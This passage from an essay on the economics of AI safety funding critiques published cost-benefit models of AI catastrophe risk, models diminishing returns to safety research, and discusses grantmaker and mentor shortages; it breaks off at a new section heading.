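In the baseline, $k = 10 \times \ln 2 = 6.93$. Spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or one year's GDP in all, halves the removable risk, lowering total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

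The value of life needs two adjustments. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left now but only 30 when the risk arrives, so 180 falls to 135. Discounting by 1 percent a year for ten years brings it to about 122. Putting all this into the condition for the best choice gives

$$e^{6.93s} = 6.93 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 122 \times (1-s)^2 = 4.23\,(1-s)^2$$

The factor $(1-s)^2$ appears because people who have already given up a lot of consumption value the rest more highly. At $s = 0.158$, both sides of the equation are about 3.0, so the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Spending that much lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

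If the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, 4.23 becomes 0.423. With no spending, the left side is then 1 and the right side is 0.423. More spending raises the left side and lowers the right, so the two sides are never equal. Even the first dollar of spending costs more than it is worth, so the best amount to spend is zero.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each quantity at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. The average isn't a recommended budget, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to reality, and the best single choice may differ from the average.

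### A mismatch between costs and benefits

The 15.8 percent doesn't fit with Jones's other figures. He values removing the entire 1 percent risk at 1.2 years' GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about 0.4 years' GDP. The programme therefore costs roughly four times as much as its benefits.

The trouble lies in the units. The value of remaining life, 122, is in years of consumption. People pay the share $s$ in each of ten years, but the equation includes the cost of only one. Counting all ten payments divides the right side by ten:

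$$e^{6.93s} = 0.423\,(1-s)^2$$

This is the same equation as for a 0.1 percent risk, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The table shows the other cases Jones reports with the correction applied.

| Case | Best share of GDP a year, as published | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
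| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0 |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Value of a life $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future person counted for each living person | 29.5% | 4.9% |

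Most of the simulations would also give zero.

One could instead read the 15.8 percent as a share of a single year's GDP, or about 1.6 percent a year for a decade. The costs then match the benefits, but only if spending is ten times as effective as Jones assumes, so that spending one year's GDP would remove 99.9 percent of the removable risk instead of half.

The correction leaves a strong case for spending if the risk is higher. With a ten-year period, it is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten, so a 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, the figure Jones published for a 0.5 percent risk. Five percent was the median answer in the large survey by Grace and colleagues, although that survey didn't ask about the next ten years alone. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

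The rough estimate also shrinks when spread over ten years, from 1.8 percent of one year's consumption to 0.18 percent a year. For the United States, where 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion according to Gilson (2026), that would be about $56 billion a year. This is still about 30 times what the main AI safety donors were expected to give in 2026, but it depends entirely on the guessed elasticity of 0.01.

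Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and wrote in August 2025 slides that $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. Either claim may be true, but the published baseline supports neither, because its assumptions about the effectiveness of spending are so pessimistic that no amount would be worth spending.

### How effective would the spending have to be?

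Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether the benefits would exceed the cost to the US government, which would be less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect the measures to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

Their calculation is short. Forecasts keep the world's population below 9 billion until 2035, so such a catastrophe would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. Lowering its chance by 0.1 points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount by 7 percent a year:

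$$\frac{\$1.27\ \text{trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\ \text{billion}$$

The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions. If they reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which the two consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost, using the main government value of life and a 3 percent discount rate.

This case succeeds where Jones's corrected baseline fails mainly because it assumes that each dollar reduces risk about 30 times as much. Jones assumes that spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers it by 0.1 points. The two estimates cover different risks, and much of the $400 billion would go to defences against disease, which people understand better than AI. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers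 to picture a vast number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

Jones's risk function probably undervalues small budgets in particular, because under it the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. Research rarely works like that, since people usually start with the most promising projects. Spending a year's GDP might remove no more than half the risk, yet the first few billion dollars might still remove a useful part of it. How quickly the returns fall is a separate empirical question.

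A break-even figure avoids having to guess how much each level of spending would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. On their cautious values, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A good test for dangerous abilities, or a better way to detect deception, could plausibly do that much. But $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, less than the $1.8 billion that donors were expected to give in 2026. Their calculation is good evidence that work on roughly the present scale is worth paying for, but we can infer little from it about a budget a hundred times larger.

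### What a planner would pay for complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and reach a more dramatic conclusion. In their model, a planner cares about human consumption now and indefinitely into the future. AI systems have taken over the main decisions in the economy, which makes consumption grow by 5 to 40 percent a year. These systems may turn out, either immediately or later, to have goals that conflict with human survival. The planner can eliminate both risks by paying a fixed share of consumption every year forever.

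For their main estimates of this payment, Growiec and Prettner measure the benefit of consumption by its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Giving up a share $w$ of consumption every year then lowers total welfare by $-\ln(1-w)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the annual discount rate. A risk $p$ of immediate extinction lowers expected welfare by $p$ times the value of the whole future. Setting the two losses equal gives

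$$w = 1 - e^{-p\,(\ln C_0 + g/\rho)}$$

where $C_0$ is consumption today and $g$ is its growth rate. Their published figures fit a value of about 10.8 for $\ln C_0$. With a 1 percent risk, 5 percent growth and a 5 percent discount rate, the planner would pay

$$w = 1 - e^{-0.01 \times 11.8} \approx 11\%$$

Adding a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years raises this to 12 percent, the lowest result they report for that pair of risks. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the result is 25 percent. They therefore conclude that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year even when the risks are small.

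This exceeds what Jones's corrected model supports mainly because Growiec and Prettner price the complete removal of the risk. In Jones's model, the typical person's spending only lowers the risk somewhat, by an amount that depends on how effective the spending is. A person might give a tenth of their income to eliminate a risk but nothing to reduce it very slightly. The closest figure in Jones's paper is the value of removing the whole risk, which is 1.2 years' GDP, or 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Growiec and Prettner's planner keeps paying forever because their model includes an endless and rapidly growing future.

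The result also depends on the level of consumption at which the model treats life as no better than death. A value of 10.8 for $\ln C_0$ means that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If the level were a fiftieth of today's consumption, the 11 percent would fall to about 5 percent.

Growiec and Prettner link the pair of 1 percent risks to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the danger below 0.01 percent. But both risks apply only after an AI takeover, which has a 0.5 percent chance in the illustration they fit to LeCun's estimate. Before knowing whether a takeover would occur, someone with that view would pay around a two-hundredth as much for complete safety. In the lowest case, that is about 0.06 percent of consumption.

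Their planner's attitude to risk matters even more. With logarithmic utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction in exchange for faster growth. If extra consumption loses value only somewhat faster, as most studies of individuals suggest, the planner would refuse any risk above 0.28 percent. On that assumption, the best policy may be not to build such systems until they are almost completely safe.

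### Counting future generations

Jones's baseline places no value on people not yet born. To test the effect of a little concern for them, he adds one future person for each person now alive, and values that person's whole life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The published estimate of the best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. In the simulations, the average best share rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the proportion of simulations in which spending nothing is best falls from 33.1 to 15.0 percent. After the correction for ten years of costs, the same change raises the baseline result from zero to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

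Bostrom's calculation, with at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, would justify spending far more. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations exaggerate the value of reducing risk now, even if future lives count fully.

One of his objections is that humanity has to survive every century, and people today can do little about the risks in distant ones. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century alone. Cutting the total risk of extinction within that billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point would therefore require making the world enormously safer for millions of centuries.

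Thorstad also objects that these calculations leave out the other dangers that would remain after someone had dealt with one of them. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, the expected number of further centuries is

$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = 4$$

At a billion lives per century, Bostrom's scenario would contain about 4 billion future lives on average. Pessimism weakens arguments that rely on the far future, because the more dangerous someone thinks the world is in general, the fewer future lives they can expect to save by removing one danger.

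Finally, Thorstad argues that the future population may be much smaller than the number of people the Earth could support. Demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. If women go on to have 1.66 children each on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

These are good objections to Bostrom's figure, but they assume that the danger stays high. Some philosophers think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside. If it is true, surviving the next century would be worth far more than his calculations suggest. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that economists already discount the future for the chance that nobody will be alive then, but expresses doubt that this defeats the case for caring about the far future.

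None of this affects Jones's baseline, which doesn't count future people at all. His modest alternative adds only about 8 billion future people, fewer than the 20 to 30 billion in the low population forecast. Someone could accept much of Thorstad's argument and still give future people that much weight. Whether they should is a moral question, since many people deny that it is a loss when someone never exists.

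Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to rely on that premise. A government that followed it fully would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would soon throw it out. Shulman and Thornley count only the lives a catastrophe would cut short, and about 80 percent of the benefit they calculate goes to Americans alive now.

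### From a safety budget to a research budget

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world vastly underinvests in AI safety research. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) draws the same conclusion from Jones's paper (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post estimates that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the roughly $100 million that the world spent in 2024. The $100 million figure is too low, since Coefficient Giving by itself committed $168 million to safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. The bigger problem is that the post compares research spending with a budget for everything that might reduce the danger.

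Jones's possible measures include slowing AI down, concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine, making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, says that the only known method is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. This is too strong, because a test that keeps one dangerous model off the market also reduces risk. But slowing down could easily account for most of the cost. In the Covid-19 comparison, the 4 percent of GDP was lost output and did not include vaccine research. A similar sacrifice for AI could consist largely of delayed products, with only a small part going to researchers.

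Slowing down AI also doesn't fit Jones's model well, because he takes the growth of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so a full calculation would have to optimize safety spending and the speed of development together and include the benefits people lose by waiting.

Even a budget meant entirely for research might not buy much research. The Center for AI Safety estimated that a year of a talented scientist's work costs $500,000. At that price, 1 percent of American GDP would pay for 620,000 scientists, about a thousand times the technical staff at safety organisations and six times Leech's estimate of the number of academic computer scientists working on AI. There aren't that many suitable people, so even if some of the money went to computing power, a government that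 tried to spend it all at once would mostly raise salaries and fund weaker projects.

Countries also have a reason to let others pay. Chevalier notes that almost nobody outside the United States and Europe spends meaningfully on asteroid defence, and she expects the temptation to leave it to others to be greater with AI, where slowing down means giving up profits. Each government counts only the benefit to its own citizens, which is a reason to expect too little spending. It also means that if a rich country adopted costly limits on AI, others could undo part of the gain.

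The probability of catastrophe is as uncertain as the effectiveness of spending. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent, with 0.38 percent for a group of skilled forecasters. In Jones's corrected baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 2.4 percent, so the forecasters' figure gives a budget of zero, while the highest estimates give a very large one. But that threshold depends on how effective the spending is, so agreeing on the probability would not be enough to settle the budget. If each dollar did 30 times as much good, the threshold would fall to about 0.08 percent, and the forecasters' figure would also justify some spending.

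Lashkari also questions using a single probability. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. A planner who shares that dislike might prepare for the worst credible probability, which would usually justify spending more than the average estimate does.

A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post observed that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Shulman and Thornley's measures also look more expensive per life saved than those charities. If spending $400 billion lowered the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. With their preferred reduction of 0.5 points, the cost would be $16,000 per life.

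Either figure is a bargain for a government that pays millions of dollars for each life saved by safer roads. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety would need a lower cost per life saved. AI research might achieve that, since its share of the $400 billion is small and its first projects could be much more effective than the average measure on the list. Impatient_Longtermist agreed with the commenter but replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the higher value of life and count mainly their own citizens.

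## How quickly do the returns to extra research fall?

The cost-benefit estimates disagree largely because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. But there is a theory of how that amount should change as a field grows, and some evidence from older fields on whether it is right.

### Average and marginal impact

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post from April 2026, calculates how much good one researcher does by dividing the whole field's estimated effect by the number of researchers. In its middle case, 500 billion years of human life are at stake, and five years of research have a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. That saves 12.5 billion years of life on average, or 5 million for each of 2,500 researchers. In its most cautious case, 10,000 people work for 20 years and each saves 830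 years of life on average.

Both figures are averages, but someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure, which is usually smaller because the field takes up its most promising projects first. A similar career estimate started from a 10 percent chance that the alignment community would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided it by the expected number of people in the community. One reader objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would.

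Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a 10 percent chance of success and a group of 500 has a 9 percent chance. On average, each of the 1,000 adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of success. But the second 500 add only one percentage point in total, or 1 in 50,000 each. Someone deciding whether to join the second 500 would therefore overestimate their contribution by a factor of five if they used the average.

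The same reader proposed spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality. The reader thought that if the next doubling would remove 5 to 10 percent of the risk, the corrected figure would be only a bit smaller than the original. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much risk one believes the next doubling would remove. The author accepted the point and added a question to the spreadsheet about what would happen if the community were half its size.

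The next recruit may also differ in ability from the average one. If a few people do most of the valuable work and most of them have already joined, new recruits will tend to contribute less than average. A recruit who takes a job that someone almost as good would have filled adds only the difference between their contribution and what that other person would have contributed.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* accounts for this kind of replacement in its estimate for one extra early-career researcher. Its author later could not say where one of the inputs had come from, suspected that others were wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply. Such estimates help show which assumptions matter, but nobody should quote their results as measurements.

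### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in 2014 why doublings might be the natural unit. He considered problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Each has a difficulty $D$, the amount of work needed to solve it, and any less work achieves nothing.

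Nobody knows $D$ in advance, often not even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range, from $X$ to $10X$, has more than a 30 percent chance of containing $D$. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the effort by the same factor, such beliefs form a wide, fairly smooth hump. He approximates the hump by a flat box that runs from $x$, the least work that could plausibly be enough, to $y$, the most that could plausibly be needed. The chance that $z$ units of work solve the problem is then the fraction of the box that lies below $z$:

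$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Replacing $z$ with $2z$ adds $\ln 2/\ln(y/x)$, whatever $z$ was. Each doubling of effort therefore adds the same chance of success.

Suppose the work needed to make very advanced AI safe lies somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million research years, with each doubling in that range equally likely to be enough. The range covers a factor of 10,000, so each doubling adds $0.693/9.21$, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. After 10,000 research years, the chance that the problem has been solved is 25 percent. If it remains unsolved, that suggests the problem is harder, but it also rules out the easiest quarter of the possibilities, which raises the next doubling's chance of success to about 10 percent.

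The answer is similar if we know nothing about the scale of a problem and set no upper limit on it. Cotton-Barratt shows that the chance of success from one more unit of work is then $\alpha/z$, where $\alpha$ is a constant reflecting how hard such problems usually are. In both versions, ten times as much past work makes the next unit a tenth as likely to succeed, apart from the adjustment for earlier failure.

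### From doublings to a budget

Let $E$ be the total research years so far, and let $k$ be the amount by which each doubling of that total lowers the probability of catastrophe. The next research year then lowers it by

$$\frac{k}{E \ln 2}$$

If each doubling of total research lowers the risk by one percentage point, then after 10,000 research years, one more year lowers it by about 1.4 in a million. The people counted in the 2022 and 2025 tallies of safety organisations have probably done about 5,000 years of research so far, so 10,000 is a reasonable figure if it also includes some academics outside those organisations.

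| Research years already done | Risk removed by the next research year | Cost of the next percentage point, at $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 in a million | $0.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.4 in a million | $5 billion |
| 100,000 | 0.14 in a million | $50 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 in a million | $500 billion |

An older forum calculation used the same assumption about returns. Its inputs were 350 people working on AI safety, an ideal workforce of 100,000, and a 20-percentage-point cut in the risk if the field reached that size. On those figures, one extra career would lower the risk by 49 in a million. With 1,100 people, the same formula gives 16 in a million, so the field's growth since then has cut the value of joining by two-thirds.

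To find the optimal total, let $V$ be the value of avoiding the catastrophe and $c$ the cost of a research year. Research is worth adding until the next year's benefit, $kV/(E\ln 2)$, equals its cost. That happens at

$$E^* = \frac{kV}{c \ln 2}$$

If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, $V$ is $3.4 quadrillion. At one percentage point per doubling and $500,000 per research year, the optimal total is 98 million research years, which would cost $49 trillion, or about a year and a half of American GDP. In Jones's corrected baseline, which used the same value of life, the optimal spending was zero because he assumed that small budgets remove hardly any risk.

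The optimal total is so large because the stakes are worth billions of research years and logarithmic returns never level off. It is much smaller if the money has a very good alternative use. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would value 8 billion lives at $40 trillion. The optimal total would then be 1.2 million research years, costing $577 billion, which is still far beyond the size of the present field.

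The formula also doesn't limit how much risk research can remove. Going from 10,000 research years to 98 million takes about 13 doublings, which would remove 13 percentage points of risk. If the total risk is only 5 percent, five doublings would eliminate it, at 320,000 research years, and any further research would be wasted. Doing 98 million research years within a decade would also take nearly 10 million people, about a hundred times as many as Leech's 100,000 academics. Hiring on that scale would push $c$ far above $500,000.

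### Fields with many problems

AI safety is a collection of problems, and a field can have logarithmic returns even when everyone knows how hard each problem is. Suppose ten problems take one research year each, ten take ten years and ten take a hundred, and solving any of them is equally beneficial. The first group takes 10 research years to solve, the second 100 and the third 1,000, so each group takes ten times as much research as the one before for the same benefit.

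Cotton-Barratt needs three assumptions to get this result for a real field. The problems' difficulties must span several orders of magnitude, harder problems must be as valuable as easier ones, and no single discovery may dwarf the rest. He also used a simple model to test the case where researchers know nothing about their problems and work on all of them at once. The model had 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Going from 200 to 1,000 units of work cut the return on the next unit by a factor of 4, compared with 5 under the logarithmic rule. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut it by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the rule. Cotton-Barratt distrusts this slower decline because researchers in his model run out of questions, while real fields usually find new ones.

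The assumption about value is doubtful for AI safety. Supervising systems much more capable than their supervisors is probably both harder and more important than keeping today's chatbots from giving bad advice. If the hard problems are the valuable ones, returns fall more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts, and a field that starts with the easy problems will look less useful than it could become.

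The rule also helps in comparing the tractability of different problems. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula for benefit per dollar that resembles the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies less than people think. If an ordinary problem has a 10 percent chance of being solved with one doubling of resources, a problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. According to the post, most solvable problems are easier than that. On this view, calling AI safety a thousand times less tractable than other causes amounts to saying that it may be impossible.

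### Evidence from older fields

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the logarithmic rule in 1978 by observing that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt, who found Rescher's work only after deriving the rule himself, adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially. He grants that the pattern in drugs may not be due only to the easiest discoveries running out.

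The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster. Bloom and colleagues calculated that growth per unit of research had fallen by a factor of 41, and that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

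This fits the logarithmic rule if each doubling of chip density counts as one unit of progress, because each unit then takes a constant multiple of the previous effort. But density itself grew enormously, so the returns look much better if progress is measured by density. The choice of measure also matters for AI safety, where a discovery might remove a fixed number of percentage points of risk or a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 10 percent, ten doublings of research effort eliminate it when each removes one percentage point, but only reduce it to 3.5 percent when each removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

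Over many doublings of research, it is more plausible that each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining risk than a fixed amount, since risk cannot fall below zero and the last part of a problem tends to be the hardest. Over two or three doublings, the two assumptions give nearly the same answer. If each doubling removes 5 to 10 percent of the remaining risk, the elasticity is 0.07 to 0.15, well above the 0.01 that Jones guessed for safety spending in general.

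Chip research also shows that falling productivity is a poor reason to stop. As productivity fell, companies hired 18 times as many researchers because faster chips were still worth the expense.

Returns may fall more slowly in young fields than the logarithmic rule predicts. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. Under a square-root rule, quadrupling the effort halves the value of the next unit instead of quartering it. AI safety is a young field, but the number of important contributors is a weak measure of progress.

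### When doublings mislead

The rule also covers problems that yield nothing until someone solves them completely, because Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that kind of problem. The rule fails when people know something about how much research a solution needs. If a safety method will certainly need 1,000 research years of routine testing plus an unknown amount of invention, the first 1,000 years cannot produce a solution, but the chance of success may rise steeply after that. If a slow method would certainly work after 100,000 research years, the value of extra research rises sharply again near that point.

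Several people questioned whether any smooth curve describes research talent. One commenter, replying to the reader who proposed counting doublings, gave the example of a brilliant researcher who is worth a hundred others but could not make AI safe alone, although an organisation built around that person might. Returns would then rise before they fall. This is a reason to support some large, well-organised teams, but it doesn't show how many. The commenter also doubted that anyone could write down the true curve.

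Adding researchers also doesn't always speed up the work, because an experiment may have to finish before anyone knows what to try next, and teams working at the same time often repeat one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers makes a field progress only 41 percent faster, 1,000 people working for ten years get more than three times as far as 10,000 people working for one year, although both groups put in 10,000 years of research. Some duplication is useful, since a second team may catch the first one's mistakes, but a crash programme still gets less from each year of research than the same effort spread over time.

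Extra research can also be pointless even when the overall risk is high. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) makes this argument about humanity's chance of reaching a great future. Middling odds may reflect a belief that success is almost impossible in some cases and very easy in the others, and then work on the problem matters less than one would expect from the odds. Similarly, two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent. One may think that everything depends on the next few years of research. The other may think AI is equally likely to be easy to control or impossible to control, in which case they have no reason to fund research.

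In the earlier example, each doubling of research added 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. But if there is a 40 percent chance that companies would solve the problem anyway and a 40 percent chance that no amount of research could solve it, extra research can make a difference only in the remaining 20 percent of cases. A doubling then adds 1.5 points. This is the most important adjustment to the rule, and two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the value of more research because they estimate these chances differently.

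Cotton-Barratt points out that if someone doesn't do a piece of research now, someone else will probably do it later, so its value is the lead it gives the field at each later date. As the field grows, that lead shrinks relative to the total. One extra year of research on top of 10,000 is a gain of 0.01 percent, but only 0.001 percent once the total reaches 100,000. $E$ should therefore be the field's total when the danger arrives, which may be much larger than today's.

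The logarithmic rule is a reasonable default for an increase of a few doublings, but there is little reason to use it for a budget of trillions of dollars. No safety field has ever been that large, and the assumptions about talent and remaining risk would no longer hold at that scale.

### Grantmakers, managers and mentors

All these calculations assume that money turns into research, but in 2026 money is growing much faster than staff. Tripling the field's yearly work, to match the growth in Coefficient Giving's commitments, would take about 1.6 doublings. At the recent rate, staff grow by about a third of a doubling a year.

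Some AI safety grantmakers say that the bottleneck is a shortage of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, JulianHazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, lukeprog (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, most of that money would go unspent for another year.

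The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and noted that people hired by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a month or two manage to give away millions. In reply, lukeprog listed several reasons a good organisation might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or be waiting for a review that Coefficient Giving's staff had no time to do. Or it might have good uses for more money, but not as good as the funder's other options.

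That last reason directly concerns marginal returns, and it comes from a funder that sees more of the field than anyone else. It means that the next dollar at some respected organisations still does good, but Coefficient Giving expects to do more good elsewhere, mostly by starting new organisations. Its staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help the new group start, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

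Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, used a rough calculation to check whether there is a shortage of grantmakers. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 grantmakers fund them, each grantmaker is responsible for 28 people, or about three organisations of ordinary size. Many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grants, and renewing a grant should be quick. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the calculation should use the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and suggested that if there is plenty of money, some talented grantmakers might do more good by working on AI safety directly.

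Abramovitch's ratio is good evidence that reading applications is not the main constraint. It is weaker evidence about the search for founders, because the relevant people are not yet in the field. The funders' account is somewhat less reliable because both posts were meant to attract applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* agrees that much of the new money might take years to deploy, but discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But lukeprog reports that the funder closed an open call for proposals because it lacked the staff, and that it routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned for. An organisation that only wanted more applications would have little reason to do either.

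Funders with too few grantmakers can spend faster by checking grants less carefully. When a commenter suggested this, JulianHazell replied that funders already seemed to be doing it. Less careful checking lowers the average quality of the research funded, so each dollar buys less quality-adjusted effort.

Good projects have been scarce for some time. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), acknowledged that a lack of staff had limited its grants, but said that searches for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

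New organisations can grow quickly. In August 2023, four people who give away money through the platform Manifund provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example while raising money, so we can't infer from it how the average small grant turns out. Even in this successful case, about three years passed between the first funding and the large grant.

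AI safety has fewer experienced people than willing ones. lukeprog says Coefficient Giving has hired several grantmakers straight from university, but can take on only so many before it needs more senior managers. Research has the same problem. A participant in another discussion doubted that stipends for talented young researchers would achieve much without mentors, useful feedback and, in some cases, access to the most advanced models. One angry commenter on lukeprog's post described being told that the field needs more people and then that too many had applied. The shortage of experienced people may explain this, since an organisation can turn away hundreds of beginners and still be unable to fill a senior post.

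A shortage of mentors limits how fast the field can grow, and money cannot quickly fix that. If one in ten of the 600 technical researchers can supervise newcomers, and each takes on three a year, the field gains 180 people a year however much donors give. That is 30 percent growth, close to the actual rate. Donors can raise the limit by paying to recruit senior scientists from other fields, as with Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, because those scientists can train others.

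An independent group that lacks computing power can rent chips if it has a large enough grant, but no grant can buy it access to a model that a company has not released.

### How long the money will last

The shortage of people may make donors' current wealth look permanent. *About me and Manifund*, a talk by Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, put 2025 spending on AI safety at roughly $100 million to $500 million, about a thousandth of spending on frontier AI, and predicted that safety would grow faster than the industry. Under the logarithmic rule, where each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, a hundredfold increase would bring less than seven times the benefit of one doubling, and even that assumes all the money turns into research of the same quality.

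*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), published in November 2026, lists questions that Chen had prepared for a strategy meeting the month before. The first is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10 percent, but that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that safety funding is heavily exposed to such a crash, because the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies hold their wealth in AI, and he thinks Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in it too.

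A field that hires quickly by relying on those fortunes could therefore have to lay people off just as quickly, and lose mentors it had spent years training. Another person Chen consulted thought this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

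## Is research now worth more than research later?

A donor who can't find enough good projects this year could invest the money and pay for research later. Waiting does harm if dangerous AI systems arrive before the research is done, or if early research would have drawn other people into the field. Waiting makes sense if researchers will soon understand the problem much better, or if AI systems will soon do the same work for much less money.

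### Preparing for an early arrival

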